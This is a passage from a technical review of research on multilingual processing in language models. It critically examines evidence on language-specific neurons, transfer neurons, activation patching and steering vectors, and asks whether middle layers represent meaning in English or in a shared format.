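The researchers chose the stage boundaries by testing three values for each on XQuAD in Chinese and keeping the one that lowered the Chinese score most with little effect on English. On Vicuna, deactivating the Chinese neurons in the first four layers lowered the Chinese score by 1.6 points, in the first six by 0.4, and in the first eight by 10.6. Nearly the whole effect therefore depends on including layers 7 and 8. Eight was also the largest number they tried, so there is no evidence that the input stage ends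 there rather than at layer 10 or 12. On Mistral, the losses grew more steadily, from 2.5 to 9.4 to 11.7 points, and the researchers chose six layers because English lost 3.8 points at eight.

The XQuAD average includes the Chinese results used to tune the stage boundaries, so German and Spanish are cleaner evidence. Deactivating German neurons in Vicuna's input stage lowered the German score by 9.6 points and the English score by 1.8, while deactivating Spanish neurons lowered Spanish by 3.3 and English by 1.4. On Mistral, German fell by 6.1 points and English by 0.6 in the German test, and Spanish fell by 6.6 and English by 1.7 in the Spanish test. The input-stage result therefore holds for languages that were not used for tuning, though it is weak for Spanish on Vicuna. MGSM was not used for tuning either, and deactivating input and output neurons also lowered its scores more in other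 languages than in English.

Deactivating language-specific neurons in the middle stage hurt Vicuna's XQuAD performance about as much in English as in other languages. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models rely on English, but this doesn't follow, because a language-neutral middle stage would show the same pattern.

The result is especially hard to reconcile with the translation version. Deactivating German neurons in Vicuna's middle layers lowered German arithmetic scores from 14.8 to 2.0 per cent and English scores from 20.4 to 3.6. If those layers reasoned in English, deactivating German neurons there should have affected neither score. On X-CSQA, deactivating German neurons in the middle attention blocks lowered the English score by 23.0 points and the German score by only 0.4. Neurons that affect English so much more than German are not German neurons in any useful sense, and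 PLND most likely picked up general-purpose neurons in these layers.

Mistral doesn't fit the pattern either. Switching off middle-stage neurons lowered XQuAD scores by 8.6 points in other languages and only 3.9 in English, which looks more like damage to an input stage. On MGSM, switching off random middle-layer neurons lowered the English score by 6.8 points, compared with 7.8 for language-specific ones, a difference of two or three of the 250 problems. In the other languages, scores fell by 7.9 points with language-specific neurons off and 2.3 with random ones off, but under MWork that kind of dependence should lie outside the middle attention blocks. Middle feed-forward neurons can hardly be responsible, because switching them off along with the input and output neurons gave almost the same MGSM scores as switching off the input and output neurons alone.

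Deactivating language-specific neurons in the feed-forward blocks lowered scores on knowledge questions by only about 2 points, and this is the evidence that those blocks hold multilingual knowledge. The effect is at least selective, since deactivating random neurons in the same blocks lowered scores in other languages by half a point or less. But deactivating attention neurons lowered scores in other languages by about 9 points on the same questions. The benchmark therefore depends on both kinds of block, which makes it a poor way to tell retrieval from reasoning.

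The output stage has the weakest evidence. On XLSum, Zhao and colleagues compared deactivating its neurons only with deactivating random ones, never with deactivating language-specific neurons from the input or middle stage. Deactivating the output-stage neurons lowered the average score by 0.9 points on Vicuna (the paper prints 1.1) and 1.5 on Mistral, where Chinese accounted for more than half of the loss. Deactivating a language's neurons in all layers had reduced the same scores almost to zero, so most of that drop must come from earlier layers or from the combined damage across layers. A summary in English would score close to zero against a Chinese reference, so the models must have kept writing mostly in the right language without their output-stage neurons. If the output stage had failed, they should have given sensible answers in the wrong language, which *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*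 (2025) reports for some answers by Llama 3 8B after a different deactivation.

The selective damage in the early layers survives all this, as does a weaker case for some shared machinery in the middle of Vicuna. The claim that the middle stage is English does not, because none of the four tests deactivated English neurons and then asked a question in another language. (The researchers also fine-tuned the neurons they found, and applied PLND to BLOOMZ and Chinese Llama, but neither experiment fills this gap.)

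### Where other methods find such neurons

Two other teams looked for language-specific neurons in 2024, and both compared languages from the start. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, considered only feed-forward neurons and recorded how often each one was active, meaning above zero, on Wikipedia text in seven languages. They then calculated the entropy of these frequencies:

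LAPE = −sum of r(k) × log r(k),

where r(k) is the neuron's activation frequency in language k divided by the total over all languages. LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. Suppose a neuron is active on 60 per cent of Chinese tokens and 5 per cent of the tokens in each of the six other languages. Then r is 0.67 for Chinese and 0.056 for each of the rest, and the entropy is about 1.8 bits. A neuron that was equally active in all seven would have 2.8. Tang and colleagues kept the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided that they were often active in at least one language.

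They also tested how deactivating one language's neurons affected every other language, which Zhao and colleagues did not report. Most of the damage was to the intended language, but related languages were also affected. GPT-4 graded answers by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. Deactivating the French neurons lowered the model's score in French from 4.19 to 2.50, in Spanish from 3.51 to 2.29, and in Vietnamese only from 3.70 to 3.01. With its Simplified Chinese neurons deactivated, the model answered a question about climbing Everest in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English.

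Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, treated each neuron as a crude language detector. They averaged its output over each of 3,000 texts in six languages and measured how well that average separated texts in one language, such as German, from the rest. They then selected the 1,000 top-ranked neurons, which had high values for German, and the 1,000 bottom-ranked neurons, whose values tend to be low for German and are therefore just as informative. In the smallest model, the sets for any two languages overlapped by less than 5 per cent.

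Forcing these neurons to their typical German values made Llama 2 7B translate into German 66 per cent of the time when the prompt asked only for "a target language", up from zero. If the prompt named another language, the same intervention had almost no effect. Kojima and colleagues changed neurons at all depths at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the early or the late neurons caused the switch to German.

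Both teams report that the neurons are concentrated in the early and late layers, which fits the staged account well. *On the Multilingual Ability* reports this for every model it covers, from the XGLM, BLOOM and Llama 2 families. In the largest Llama 2 model, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 in the second layer, around 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. By contrast, *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neurons tied to a type of fact, such as who someone's mother is, are mostly in the middle layers.

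Tang and colleagues' layer-by-layer counts for smaller models show a less clear pattern. In Llama 2 7B, about a quarter of the language-specific neurons are in the first two layers, half are in layers 20 to 30, and only a tenth are in the last two, counting a neuron once for each language it serves. Vicuna 7B is a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, and MWork places its output stage in only the last two layers. If the neurons stayed where they were during fine-tuning, the generation test missed most of the late ones, which may be why it found so little. In BLOOM 7B, the last three of 30 layers contain nearly three-quarters of the language-specific neurons, while the first ten contain only ten in total, so an input stage would have hardly any to work with.

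The two methods therefore give different results for the early layers of BLOOM. Kojima and colleagues used smaller versions of the model than Tang and colleagues did, and defined neurons more broadly, counting 1.36 million in Llama 2 7B rather than 352,000. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

A neuron can also be active mainly in one language while contributing little to the model's performance. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) zeroed the Chinese LAPE neurons of Llama 2 7B, and its score on a Chinese exam benchmark fell from 34.7 to 34.1 per cent. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 31.7. These exams are multiple-choice, so the model hardly has to write any Chinese. Perhaps LAPE neurons matter more for producing a language than for understanding it, which would fit their late position in this model.

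Le and Li select neurons by tracing each prediction backwards to the neurons that contributed to it. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the score on a Vietnamese reading test from 37.2 to 22.3 per cent, a much larger effect. It also lowered the score on an English exam benchmark from 45.8 to 35.2, so the neurons selected this way were far from exclusive to one language. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered performance in Vietnamese more than in Chinese.

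Setting a neuron to zero is a questionable way to switch it off. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) found that zero did not produce the required effects in Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral Nemo, and had to use −1 and −2.5 instead. A negative value may do more than remove a neuron's contribution, since it can push the hidden state in the opposite direction. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaces a neuron's value with its average over the other languages, which keeps it in a normal range.

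That paper also uses a different method to find the neurons. It compares the full range of each neuron's values in each language, including negative ones, and selects neurons whose values in one language, or a small group of languages, are distinct from those in the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, 93.3 per cent of the neurons associated with Chinese were shared with at least one other language, most often Japanese, so a search for neurons that serve only Chinese would miss them.

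The results for English changed even more. LAPE had found only 836 English neurons in the largest Llama 2, against roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language, and Tang and colleagues speculated that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, deactivating the English neurons that LAPE selects did no measurable damage, but deactivating those found by the new method clearly impaired the prediction of English text. Many of the neurons found by the new method have negative values, which LAPE counts as inactive. The scarcity of English neurons may therefore be partly due to how LAPE measures activity, and it is poor evidence that English has become the model's common language.

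## How the input stage brings languages into a shared space

Zhao and colleagues found that damage to the early layers can reduce a model's performance in one language while leaving its performance in English largely intact, but this does not explain what those layers do. To process a question in Swahili, the early layers would have to join word pieces into words, identify the language, and represent the meaning in a form that the middle layers can use.

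### Joining the pieces

Researchers call the joining of word pieces detokenization. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied it in Llama 2 7B with English words that can be entered whole or in pieces. They entered "poor" as one token and then as "po" and "or". Near the end of the network, they measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the last piece and the whole word. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It was 0.91 for "poor", so the model had largely recovered the word, but only 0.48 for "error", which was split into "err" and "or".

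Both words end in the same piece, so the difference must come from the piece before it. Copying the second layer's attention output from successful words like "poor" into failed ones like "error" moved the failed runs 53 per cent of the way towards the successful word. In pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output had almost no effect, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53 per cent of the gap. Attention therefore brings a signal from the earlier piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the last piece. All twelve models in the study worked this way, mostly within the first 6 to 30 per cent of their layers.

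An earlier account, *From Tokens to Words* (2024), describes models as retrieving words from an inner lexicon in the feed-forward blocks. Busigin and Pinter argue that this can't be a simple lookup, because the match improved smoothly as they increased the feed-forward output from zero. But *From Tokens to Words* calls its lexicon "soft" and suggests that it combines several vectors, so the two accounts are closer than they seem.

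Words split into more pieces take more layers to assemble. Llama 2 had mostly assembled two-piece words by about its third layer and six-piece words by about its seventh. Swahili and Telugu words tend to break into more pieces than English ones, so they may be ready a few layers later, in which case the input stage would not end at the same layer for every language. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments used only English words that have a token of their own, and most Swahili words have no such token to compare with.

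### Registering the language

A model's hidden states can distinguish the input language after just one layer. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, averaged the hidden states of each sentence in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers, and trained a classifier on these averages to tell about 200 languages apart. Its F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.91 after the first layer and never fell below 0.88.

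Some of this is probably script recognition. Thai, the only language in the collection written in Thai script, scored nearly 1, while Hindi, which shares its script with several others, scored about 0.76. Subject matter may also help, because the texts came from news, Wikipedia and religious works in proportions that could differ between languages.

*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) found that the middle layers of a small BLOOM model became more language-neutral during training. Its classifier used the state of one random token per sentence, whereas Martins and Dunn averaged over the whole sentence, which makes faint traces of a language easier to detect. The two results may therefore be compatible.

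Early layers cannot always identify the language of a text. For example, "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week") is correct in both Portuguese and Spanish. When Martins and Dunn placed a clearly Portuguese sentence before such strings, the model's states for those strings moved towards Portuguese, and context had more effect in the middle layers than in the first and last ones. The model seems to keep revising its representation of the language well after the input stage should have finished.

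### Measuring convergence

To see whether languages converge, researchers run the same sentences through a model in two languages and compare the states layer by layer. Raw cosine similarity is misleading here, because hidden states tend to crowd into a narrow cone and even unrelated sentences can score highly. Tezuka and Inoue, in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, therefore subtract the similarity of unrelated sentences:

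gap(j) = average cos(sentence, its translation) − average cos(sentence, unrelated sentence),

with all states taken after layer j. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, the gap was small in the first and last layers and largest in between.

They also compared neighbourhoods. For each English sentence they found the five English sentences with the nearest states, did the same for its translation among the other translations, and counted how many of the five matched:

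overlap = (number of neighbours in common) ÷ 5.

If the English question "Who wrote Hamlet?" shares three neighbours with its Italian translation, the overlap is 0.6. This measure also peaked in the middle layers.

Two languages can have a high overlap even if their states lie in different places. If every Italian state moved by the same vector, the distances among Italian sentences would not change, and neither would each sentence's nearest neighbours. This helps reconcile the overlap with another of Martins and Dunn's results. In a set of 400,000 European Parliament sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French, they found that 98 to 99 per cent lay closest to the average state of their own language, even in the middle of the network. Both results would follow from Dumas and colleagues' simple model, in which a hidden state is the sum of a concept part and a language part.

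Plots can make the convergence look more complete than it is. Tezuka and Inoue plotted the hidden states of Llama 3 along the two directions in which they vary most. The clusters for different languages moved closer together towards the middle layers and separated again in the final ones, but the languages may still be separate along the thousands of directions the plot omits. Even in two dimensions, Japanese and Korean never fully merged with English, while Dutch and Italian were close to it at every layer.

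### Transfer neurons

Tezuka and Inoue propose that certain feed-forward neurons do the moving. Since neuron i adds a(i)v(i) to the hidden state, its activation times a fixed vector, it is possible to calculate where each one pushes. Type-1 neurons push states from a language's own region into the shared space, and Type-2 neurons push them from the shared space back to a language's region. A neuron's score is

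score(i) = average of [cos(h + a(i)v(i), C) − cos(h, C)],

where h is the state just before the feed-forward block and C is the centre of the region that the state should approach. A positive score means that the neuron brings the state closer.

To find the Type-1 neurons for Japanese, the researchers searched layers 1 to 20 and set C to the average of the states for English sentences and their Japanese translations. For Type-2 neurons, they searched layers 21 to 32 and used the average of the Japanese states alone. They kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores for each type, about 0.2 per cent of the model's total, and tested them on different sentences. They did the same for Dutch, Korean and Italian.

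The choice of layers forced Type-1 neurons to come before Type-2 neurons, so their order is not a finding. The researchers also assumed that the shared space is centred on English. Within the layers allowed for each type, Type-1 neurons were common in the first few layers and near the middle, while most Type-2 neurons were in the final layer.

Deactivating the Type-1 neurons sharply reduced the gap between translations and unrelated sentences, while deactivating 1,000 random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. Deactivating the Type-2 neurons delayed the states' return to their own language's region in the last layers.

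The researchers then gave Llama 3 short factual questions and selected those it had answered reasonably well. The table shows the average answer score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, and how far that score fell. It also shows how strongly the neurons' activity depended on whether a text was in the given language, on a scale from 0 to 1, where the researchers treat values above 0.1 as a correlation.

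| Language | Link to language, Type-1 | Link to language, Type-2 | Answer score | Change without Type-1 neurons | Change without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Dutch | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Italian | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |

Except for those for Japanese, the Type-1 neurons are barely specific to a language. The researchers explain that these neurons all move representations towards the same shared space, so several languages can use the same neurons, whereas each language needs its own route out of it. The overlap between the sets supports this. Of the 1,000 Type-1 neurons for Dutch, about 860 are also among those for Italian and about 560 are among those for Japanese. For Type-2 neurons, the figures are about 680 and 370. Some of the Type-1 overlap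 follows from the method, though, because half of the sentences used to compute every shared centre are English.

If the explanation is right, searches for language-specific neurons will miss most of the input stage. Tang and colleagues found almost no such neurons in the early layers of BLOOM, and that result would then be less of a problem for the staged account. However, the transfer-neuron study did not include BLOOM.

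The answer scores fit the hypothesis less well. Japanese and Korean states have to move the furthest, so deactivating the neurons that move them should lower scores most in those languages. But scores fell far more in Dutch and Italian, whose states are already close to English. The Type-1 sets may contain many neurons that the model needs for any text, and random neurons are as weak a control here as they were for Zhao and colleagues. Asking the questions in English with the same neurons deactivated would help to test this possibility.

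### Repairing wrong answers with English states

If the input stage maps a question to the wrong place in the shared space, the model should be more likely to answer it incorrectly. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this on individual questions in *Can you map it to English?*. They used three models and 24 languages other than English, with multiple-choice tasks on understanding a passage, choosing the ending of a story and identifying a cause or effect.

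The Discriminative Alignment Index (DALI) measures whether a model's states match each answer to its translation. For example, an English story begins "I am a cat" and ends with either "Meow!" or "Woof!", and the French version ends with "Miaou!" or "Ouaf!". DALI is 1 at a given layer if the English and French stories with the same ending are more similar than those with different endings, and 0 otherwise. A stricter version also requires the translations to be more similar than two stories in the same language with different endings. At layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, 92.9 per cent of Hindi stories passed the basic test and 64.9 per cent passed the strict one. A third measure is whether the opening of a question is closer to its own translation than to any other question.

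The researchers took the questions that a model answered correctly in English and compared those it also got right in the other language with those it got wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, they made 33 comparisons at the layers where alignment was highest, usually in the first half of the network. In 30 comparisons, alignment was better for the questions the model got right in both languages, but only eight of the differences were statistically significant, five of them for Hindi. The link is consistent but mostly weak, and bad translations could also produce it by making questions both harder to answer and less like the English originals.

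Activation patching gives stronger evidence. Llama 3.1 8B answered 148 of the reading questions correctly in English but incorrectly in Italian. The researchers copied one hidden state from the end of the English prompt into the Italian run at the same layer. At layer 14, copying the state of the second-to-last token corrected 68.9 per cent of the answers. As a control, they copied the state from an unrelated English question whose correct answer had the same letter. For 41.2 per cent of the answers, only the state from the matching English question produced the correction. In the other corrected answers, the copied state may have passed on only the letter.

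By about layer 25, patching that token had lost most of its effect, presumably because the answer had already reached the last token. Patching the last token became more effective in later layers and corrected almost everything at the final layer. That final-layer result is trivial, because replacing the final state replaces the Italian run's prediction with the English one.

The repair at layer 14 shows that an Italian run can use a state computed from English text, which is good evidence for a shared format. It doesn't show that the model would normally translate the Italian question into English. The English run had also produced the right answer, and a state from a successful Spanish or German run might have worked just as well. Ravisankar and colleagues compared other languages only with English, so they cannot rule this out.

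The repair also does not show that the fault lies in the input stage. The copied token comes after the whole passage and all four options, so by layer 14 its state may contain the chosen answer as well as the meaning of the question. The control rules out the transfer of a bare letter, but not of the answer's content. Copying the state could therefore repair either a failure to understand the Italian or a failure to reason about it.

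### How much the language of the question matters

*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, by Kang and colleagues, tries to separate these failures in the written reasoning of models. The researchers began a model's reasoning with a correct English translation of the question, as if the model had written it. This raised Qwen3 4B's score on easy Swahili mathematics problems from 29.3 to 88.0 per cent. To measure failures in writing the reply, they took the final answer from the reasoning rather than from the reply. This change alone raised the score only to 31.7 per cent. The two changes together raised it to 90.1 per cent.

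The best score in any language was 96.5, for English, so Swahili had a gap of 67.2 points to explain. The researchers credited each change with its average benefit with and without the other:

understanding = ½ [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] ≈ 59 points.

By the same calculation, writing the reply accounts for about 2 points. The remaining 6 points count as reasoning, although the study did not measure reasoning failures directly. Understanding accounted for most of the gap in other models and on harder problems too, mainly because of low-resource languages such as Swahili and Telugu.

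"Understanding" here means translating the question into English, the language in which these models wrote their reasoning. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model could have understood the Swahili without translating it. It does suggest that translating questions for the model would help where it misunderstands them. Kang and colleagues trained a detector to spot likely misunderstandings from the hidden state at the end of the reasoning. Translating only the questions it flagged, about a fifth of the total, raised the average score over ten languages from 81.1 to 88.0 per cent, compared with 89.4 when they translated everything.

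Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, changed the language of the question while keeping the language of the reasoning fixed. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B on about 10 billion tokens each, training each copy to reason in a different language, such as French or Swahili. Each model kept reasoning in its own language even when the question was in English. The table shows how many points each model gained from English questions on tests of school mathematics (a corrected MGSM), general knowledge (Global-MMLU-Lite), advanced science (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME) and programming (HumanEvalPlus).

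| Model reasons in | School maths | Knowledge | Science | Competition maths | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +1.3 | +3.3 | 0.0 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| German | +1.6 | +4.7 | −1.2 | +1.4 | +0.2 | +1.3 |
| French | +1.4 | +2.9 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +1.4 |
| Chinese | +7.0 | +4.6 | +3.4 | +4.7 | −1.1 | +3.7 |
| Swahili | +1.9 | +17.0 | +2.5 | +3.9 | +2.0 | +5.5 |

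Every model did better on average with English questions, even though none of these five was fine-tuned on English. Lasbordes and colleagues offer two explanations: the original model was probably trained on far more English and other European text than Swahili, and its representations of Swahili lie further from the English-aligned middle layers. The experiment tests neither explanation. Translation errors in the benchmarks could also account for part of the gain.

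Lasbordes and colleagues trained separate models to reason in English. Judging by these models, the language of the question made more difference than the language of the reasoning for Chinese and Swahili, but less for the three European languages. The results agree with Kang and colleagues that the language of the question matters most for languages far from English.

The Swahili average is mostly due to one test. An English question added 17 points on general knowledge, but no more than 4 on anything else. The knowledge questions may use rarer words, or facts may be harder for the model to retrieve when the question is in Swahili, which would not be a failure of the input stage alone.

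On school mathematics, the large gap that Kang and colleagues found almost disappeared. The Swahili model solved 93.2 per cent of the problems in Swahili and 95.0 per cent in English, while a copy of Qwen3 8B fine-tuned only on English solved 35.9 per cent of the Swahili versions. Some of the English-only model's failures may have come from trouble with the Swahili instructions, but training seems able to remove most of the difficulty, at least for simple problems.

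## What the middle layers share and how much of it is English

Ravisankar and colleagues found that a hidden state from an English prompt can correct a wrong answer in Italian. This could happen whether the middle layers work in English or in a format not tied to any language. Two kinds of experiment help distinguish these possibilities. One changes a single part of the computation, such as the concept, and checks whether the language stays the same. The other makes the same intervention with English and with another language, and compares the effects.

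### Changing the concept but not the language

Dumas and colleagues took a prompt asking Llama 2 7B to translate "book" into Italian and copied its last token's state into a prompt asking for a different word in Chinese. As they did this at later layers, the model's answer switched first to Italian and then to "book" in Italian, but it was never "book" in Chinese. By the time the state at that token contained "book", it also contained the instruction to answer in Italian.

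They therefore took a prompt that asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon" and replaced the state of that word's last token with the state of the German word for "book", at a chosen layer and every layer after it. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model produced "book" in Chinese with high probability. Starting later did not have this effect, because the last token of the prompt had already picked up the concept. So the concept and the output language can change independently.

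A model with a separate mapping for each pair of languages could still behave this way, which is why the researchers went on to average. They took the word for "book" from five prompts, in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, each with a different output language. If the state for language i is a concept part c plus a language part l(i), the average of the five is

c + [l(1) + l(2) + … + l(5)] ÷ 5.

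Averaging representations across languages preserves the concept and blurs only the language-specific parts. When Dumas and colleagues patched in this average, the probability of the correct Chinese word rose above what a single language had given. Averaging over five German–Italian prompts brought no such gain, so the benefit came from having several languages, not from smoothing out the quirks of individual prompts. They compare the effect to a majority vote, in which four languages can outvote one that the model has misread.

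Although none of these prompts contained English, the result can't show that the model doesn't use English as an internal pivot. If the model turned all five words into the English word "book", their average would still be "book". The result does count against separate mappings for each language pair, and it shows that the prompt doesn't have to supply the concept in English. The choice of words doesn't help rule out a pivot either, because they came from a list of 200 simple, drawable things that all have ordinary English names. Dumas and colleagues mention the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, as the kind of concept they did not study. A word like that would be a harder test for an English pivot.

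The model could use the averaged states to write whole definitions as well as single words. The researchers patched the states into prompts that asked for a dictionary-style definition, and the model's definitions were about as close to real ones as those it wrote when given the word itself, or slightly closer. States from translation prompts worked about as well as states from definition prompts, so the states' format does not seem to depend on the task.

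Five other models, including the largest Llama 2 and the more multilingual Aya 23 8B, also translated better from averaged states. The order in which models work out the language and the concept is less consistent across models. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, the phase that produced "lemon" in Italian was weaker than in Llama 2 7B, which suggests that these models work out the two more or less together. Dumas and colleagues also cite work on recalling facts that found the opposite order.

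### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features, which are units that are each active on only a few texts and often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model performed the task.

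The circuits for the three languages were similar but not identical. In each, features for smallness and oppositeness led to features for largeness. Other features represented the language, based partly on the opening quotation mark before the answer, and helped to select the word for "large" in that language. Of the 27 features in the parts of the circuit that looked multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. Only 10 had enough influence to remain in all three diagrams after the researchers removed minor connections.

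To check the diagrams against the real model, Lindsey and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time:

- They replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question.
- They replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question.
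- They replaced the features that identify the language. The model gave the word for "large" in the new language.

The first change required making the synonym features much stronger than normal. The answer switched at about four times their normal strength, and the researchers used six. But the threshold was roughly the same in all three languages, even though the features came from English text. If French and Chinese had their own mechanisms for synonyms, the English features should have worked less well in those languages.

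English still had an advantage. The features for largeness had stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their French or Chinese equivalents, which relied more on additional features specific to a word and language. Lindsey and colleagues describe a multilingual representation with English as the default output. The advantage they found is mostly in the links from shared features to words. A logit lens would show English in such a model even if the features themselves were not specific to English.

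One antonym is a narrow basis for a general claim, so the researchers also measured how many features a text shares with its translation. If A and B are the sets of features active on the two texts at a given layer,

overlap = (number of features in both A and B) ÷ (number in A or B).

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" compared the features active when a model read the same paragraphs, on varied topics, in English, French and Chinese, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Overlap was low at both ends of the network and highest in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly between Chinese and the two European languages. Anthropic's summary describes this as shared circuitry that increases with model scale.

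The overlap also increases with the length of the text. In *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), two members of the team, considered whether this happens because longer texts activate more irrelevant features. If so, the first and last sentences of a paragraph should overlap equally with their translations, since last sentences are no longer than first ones. In English–French pairs, last sentences tended to overlap more with their translations than first sentences did, while unrelated last sentences overlapped less with each other than unrelated first sentences. Jermyn and Gurnee's preliminary conclusion is that the model represents meaning more fully as it processes more text, and that the overlap reflects meaning.

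The circuit diagrams have larger gaps. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. The step from "opposite" to "large" also depends on which positions the attention blocks attend to, which the method does not explain. The swaps are more convincing than the diagrams because the researchers made them in the real model and recorded its answers.

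### Steering with English words

If the middle layers hold meanings in a shared format, a vector computed from English text should be able to steer a model writing in Spanish. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 2 and Llama 3 in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience that one region of the brain integrates meaning from sight, sound and language.

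They gave the models the beginnings of 1,000 Spanish texts and 1,000 Chinese product reviews to continue. To make the continuations more positive, they ran "Good" and "Bad" through the model, took the difference between their hidden states at a middle layer, and added it near the start of the text. For comparison, they did the same with "Bueno" and "Malo" in Spanish and with the equivalent pair in Chinese. The English words changed the sentiment about as well as the words in the text's own language, sometimes better, and usually did little harm to fluency or relevance.

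Wu and colleagues chose to compute the vectors from hidden states in a middle layer, which tests the format that the model computes there. Subtracting the rows for "Good" and "Bad" in the output head would have been a less reliable test, since those rows may differ in much the same way as the rows for "Bueno" and "Malo" simply because vocabularies in different languages have similar geometry.

English vectors also changed how the models completed sums. Given "4=1+", the models would normally write 3. The researchers added a vector, derived from English phrases with number words, to lower the next number by one. When the vector was strong enough, the models wrote "2+1" in more than 90 per cent of cases, which kept the sum correct. Llama evidently represents numbers in a way that vectors from English words can alter. This doesn't mean that it does arithmetic in English words, because the same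 intervention would work if "three" and "3" shared a common format.

Schut and colleagues found a clearer advantage for English. They used 72 target words, such as "animal", each with ten open-ended prompts in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. For each word, they computed a topic vector as the difference between hidden states for sentences with the word and sentences without it. They then added this vector to the model's hidden states, along with a language vector that pushed the output towards the desired language. They counted an attempt as successful if the generated sentence contained the target word and the model did not start repeating itself. In the four models they tested, English topic vectors generally worked best, even when the prompt and the output were in another language. Schut and colleagues argue that topic vectors from all languages would have worked equally well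 if the models used a universal space.

This argument is also a problem for the translation version. If the middle layers turned everything into English, a Dutch sentence about animals would already be in English before anyone computed a vector from it, and Dutch vectors should work as well as English ones. An advantage for English makes more sense if the conversion is incomplete and vectors from Dutch text keep some features of Dutch. Consistent with this, topic vectors for the same word in different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and adding language vectors brought them closer together.

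Tokenization is another possible explanation. English words break into fewer tokens, so their vectors may be cleaner. In Llama 3.1 70B, the target words averaged 1.39 tokens in English and 2.12 in German. In Mixtral 8x22B, they averaged 1.31 in English and 3.52 in Mandarin, whereas in Aya 23 35B they averaged only 1.47 in Mandarin. If tokenization is the cause, Mandarin vectors should trail English ones by much more in Mixtral than in Aya. Schut and colleagues list tokenization among their limitations, and this comparison would be an easy way to test how much it matters.

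Models may instead represent English more accurately because they have seen more of it. The averaging experiment supports this, since states from single languages were noisier than their average. If so, a vector averaged over Dutch, French and German might match the English one, which it should not do if the space itself is English.

The language vector may also work better with English topic vectors. For Dutch output, it is the states for Dutch minus the states for English. Adding it to an English topic vector would cancel any English left there, but a Dutch topic vector has no English to cancel, so adding it there may push the state too far.

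A further experiment by Schut and colleagues avoids these problems because it uses no topic vectors. They took hidden states for a question about a country's capital in two languages, such as English and Dutch, and mixed them in different proportions:

h = α × h(Dutch) + (1 − α) × h(English).

The mixtures still produced the right city, generally with an accuracy between those of the two languages, so the two states must encode the fact in compatible ways. The answer's language depended on the mix, but all four models tended most strongly toward English. This resembles the default that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, and it could likewise arise when the model chooses words rather than when it recalls the fact.

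Only Schut and colleagues found a clear gap, possibly because they steered topics with sets of sentences, while Wu and colleagues steered sentiment with single words. Wu and colleagues also compared English vectors only with vectors from the text's own language. Testing whether English is special would also require vectors from a third language, such as German vectors to steer French text.

### Translation without a mechanism for each pair

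Researchers can also look for a shared format by studying translation between many languages. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) propose that models translate through an interlingua, an intermediate representation that belongs to neither the source nor the target language. In their account, a model maps the source sentence into a common feature space and generates the target sentence from it, using mechanisms that it also needs for text in a single language.

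If this is right, the quality of a translation should depend on how good the model is at each of the two languages and not on the particular combination. Brinton and colleagues tested this with the formula

BLEU(S, T) = b₀ + b₁ × score(S) + b₂ × score(T),

where S is the source language, T is the target language and BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. When they used scores on a multilingual test of general knowledge, the formula explained much of the variation between pairs of 18 languages. R², the share of variation explained, was 0.739 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.510 for Aya 23 8B. Adding a term for the product of the two scores raised Llama's figure to 0.741 and left Aya's unchanged.

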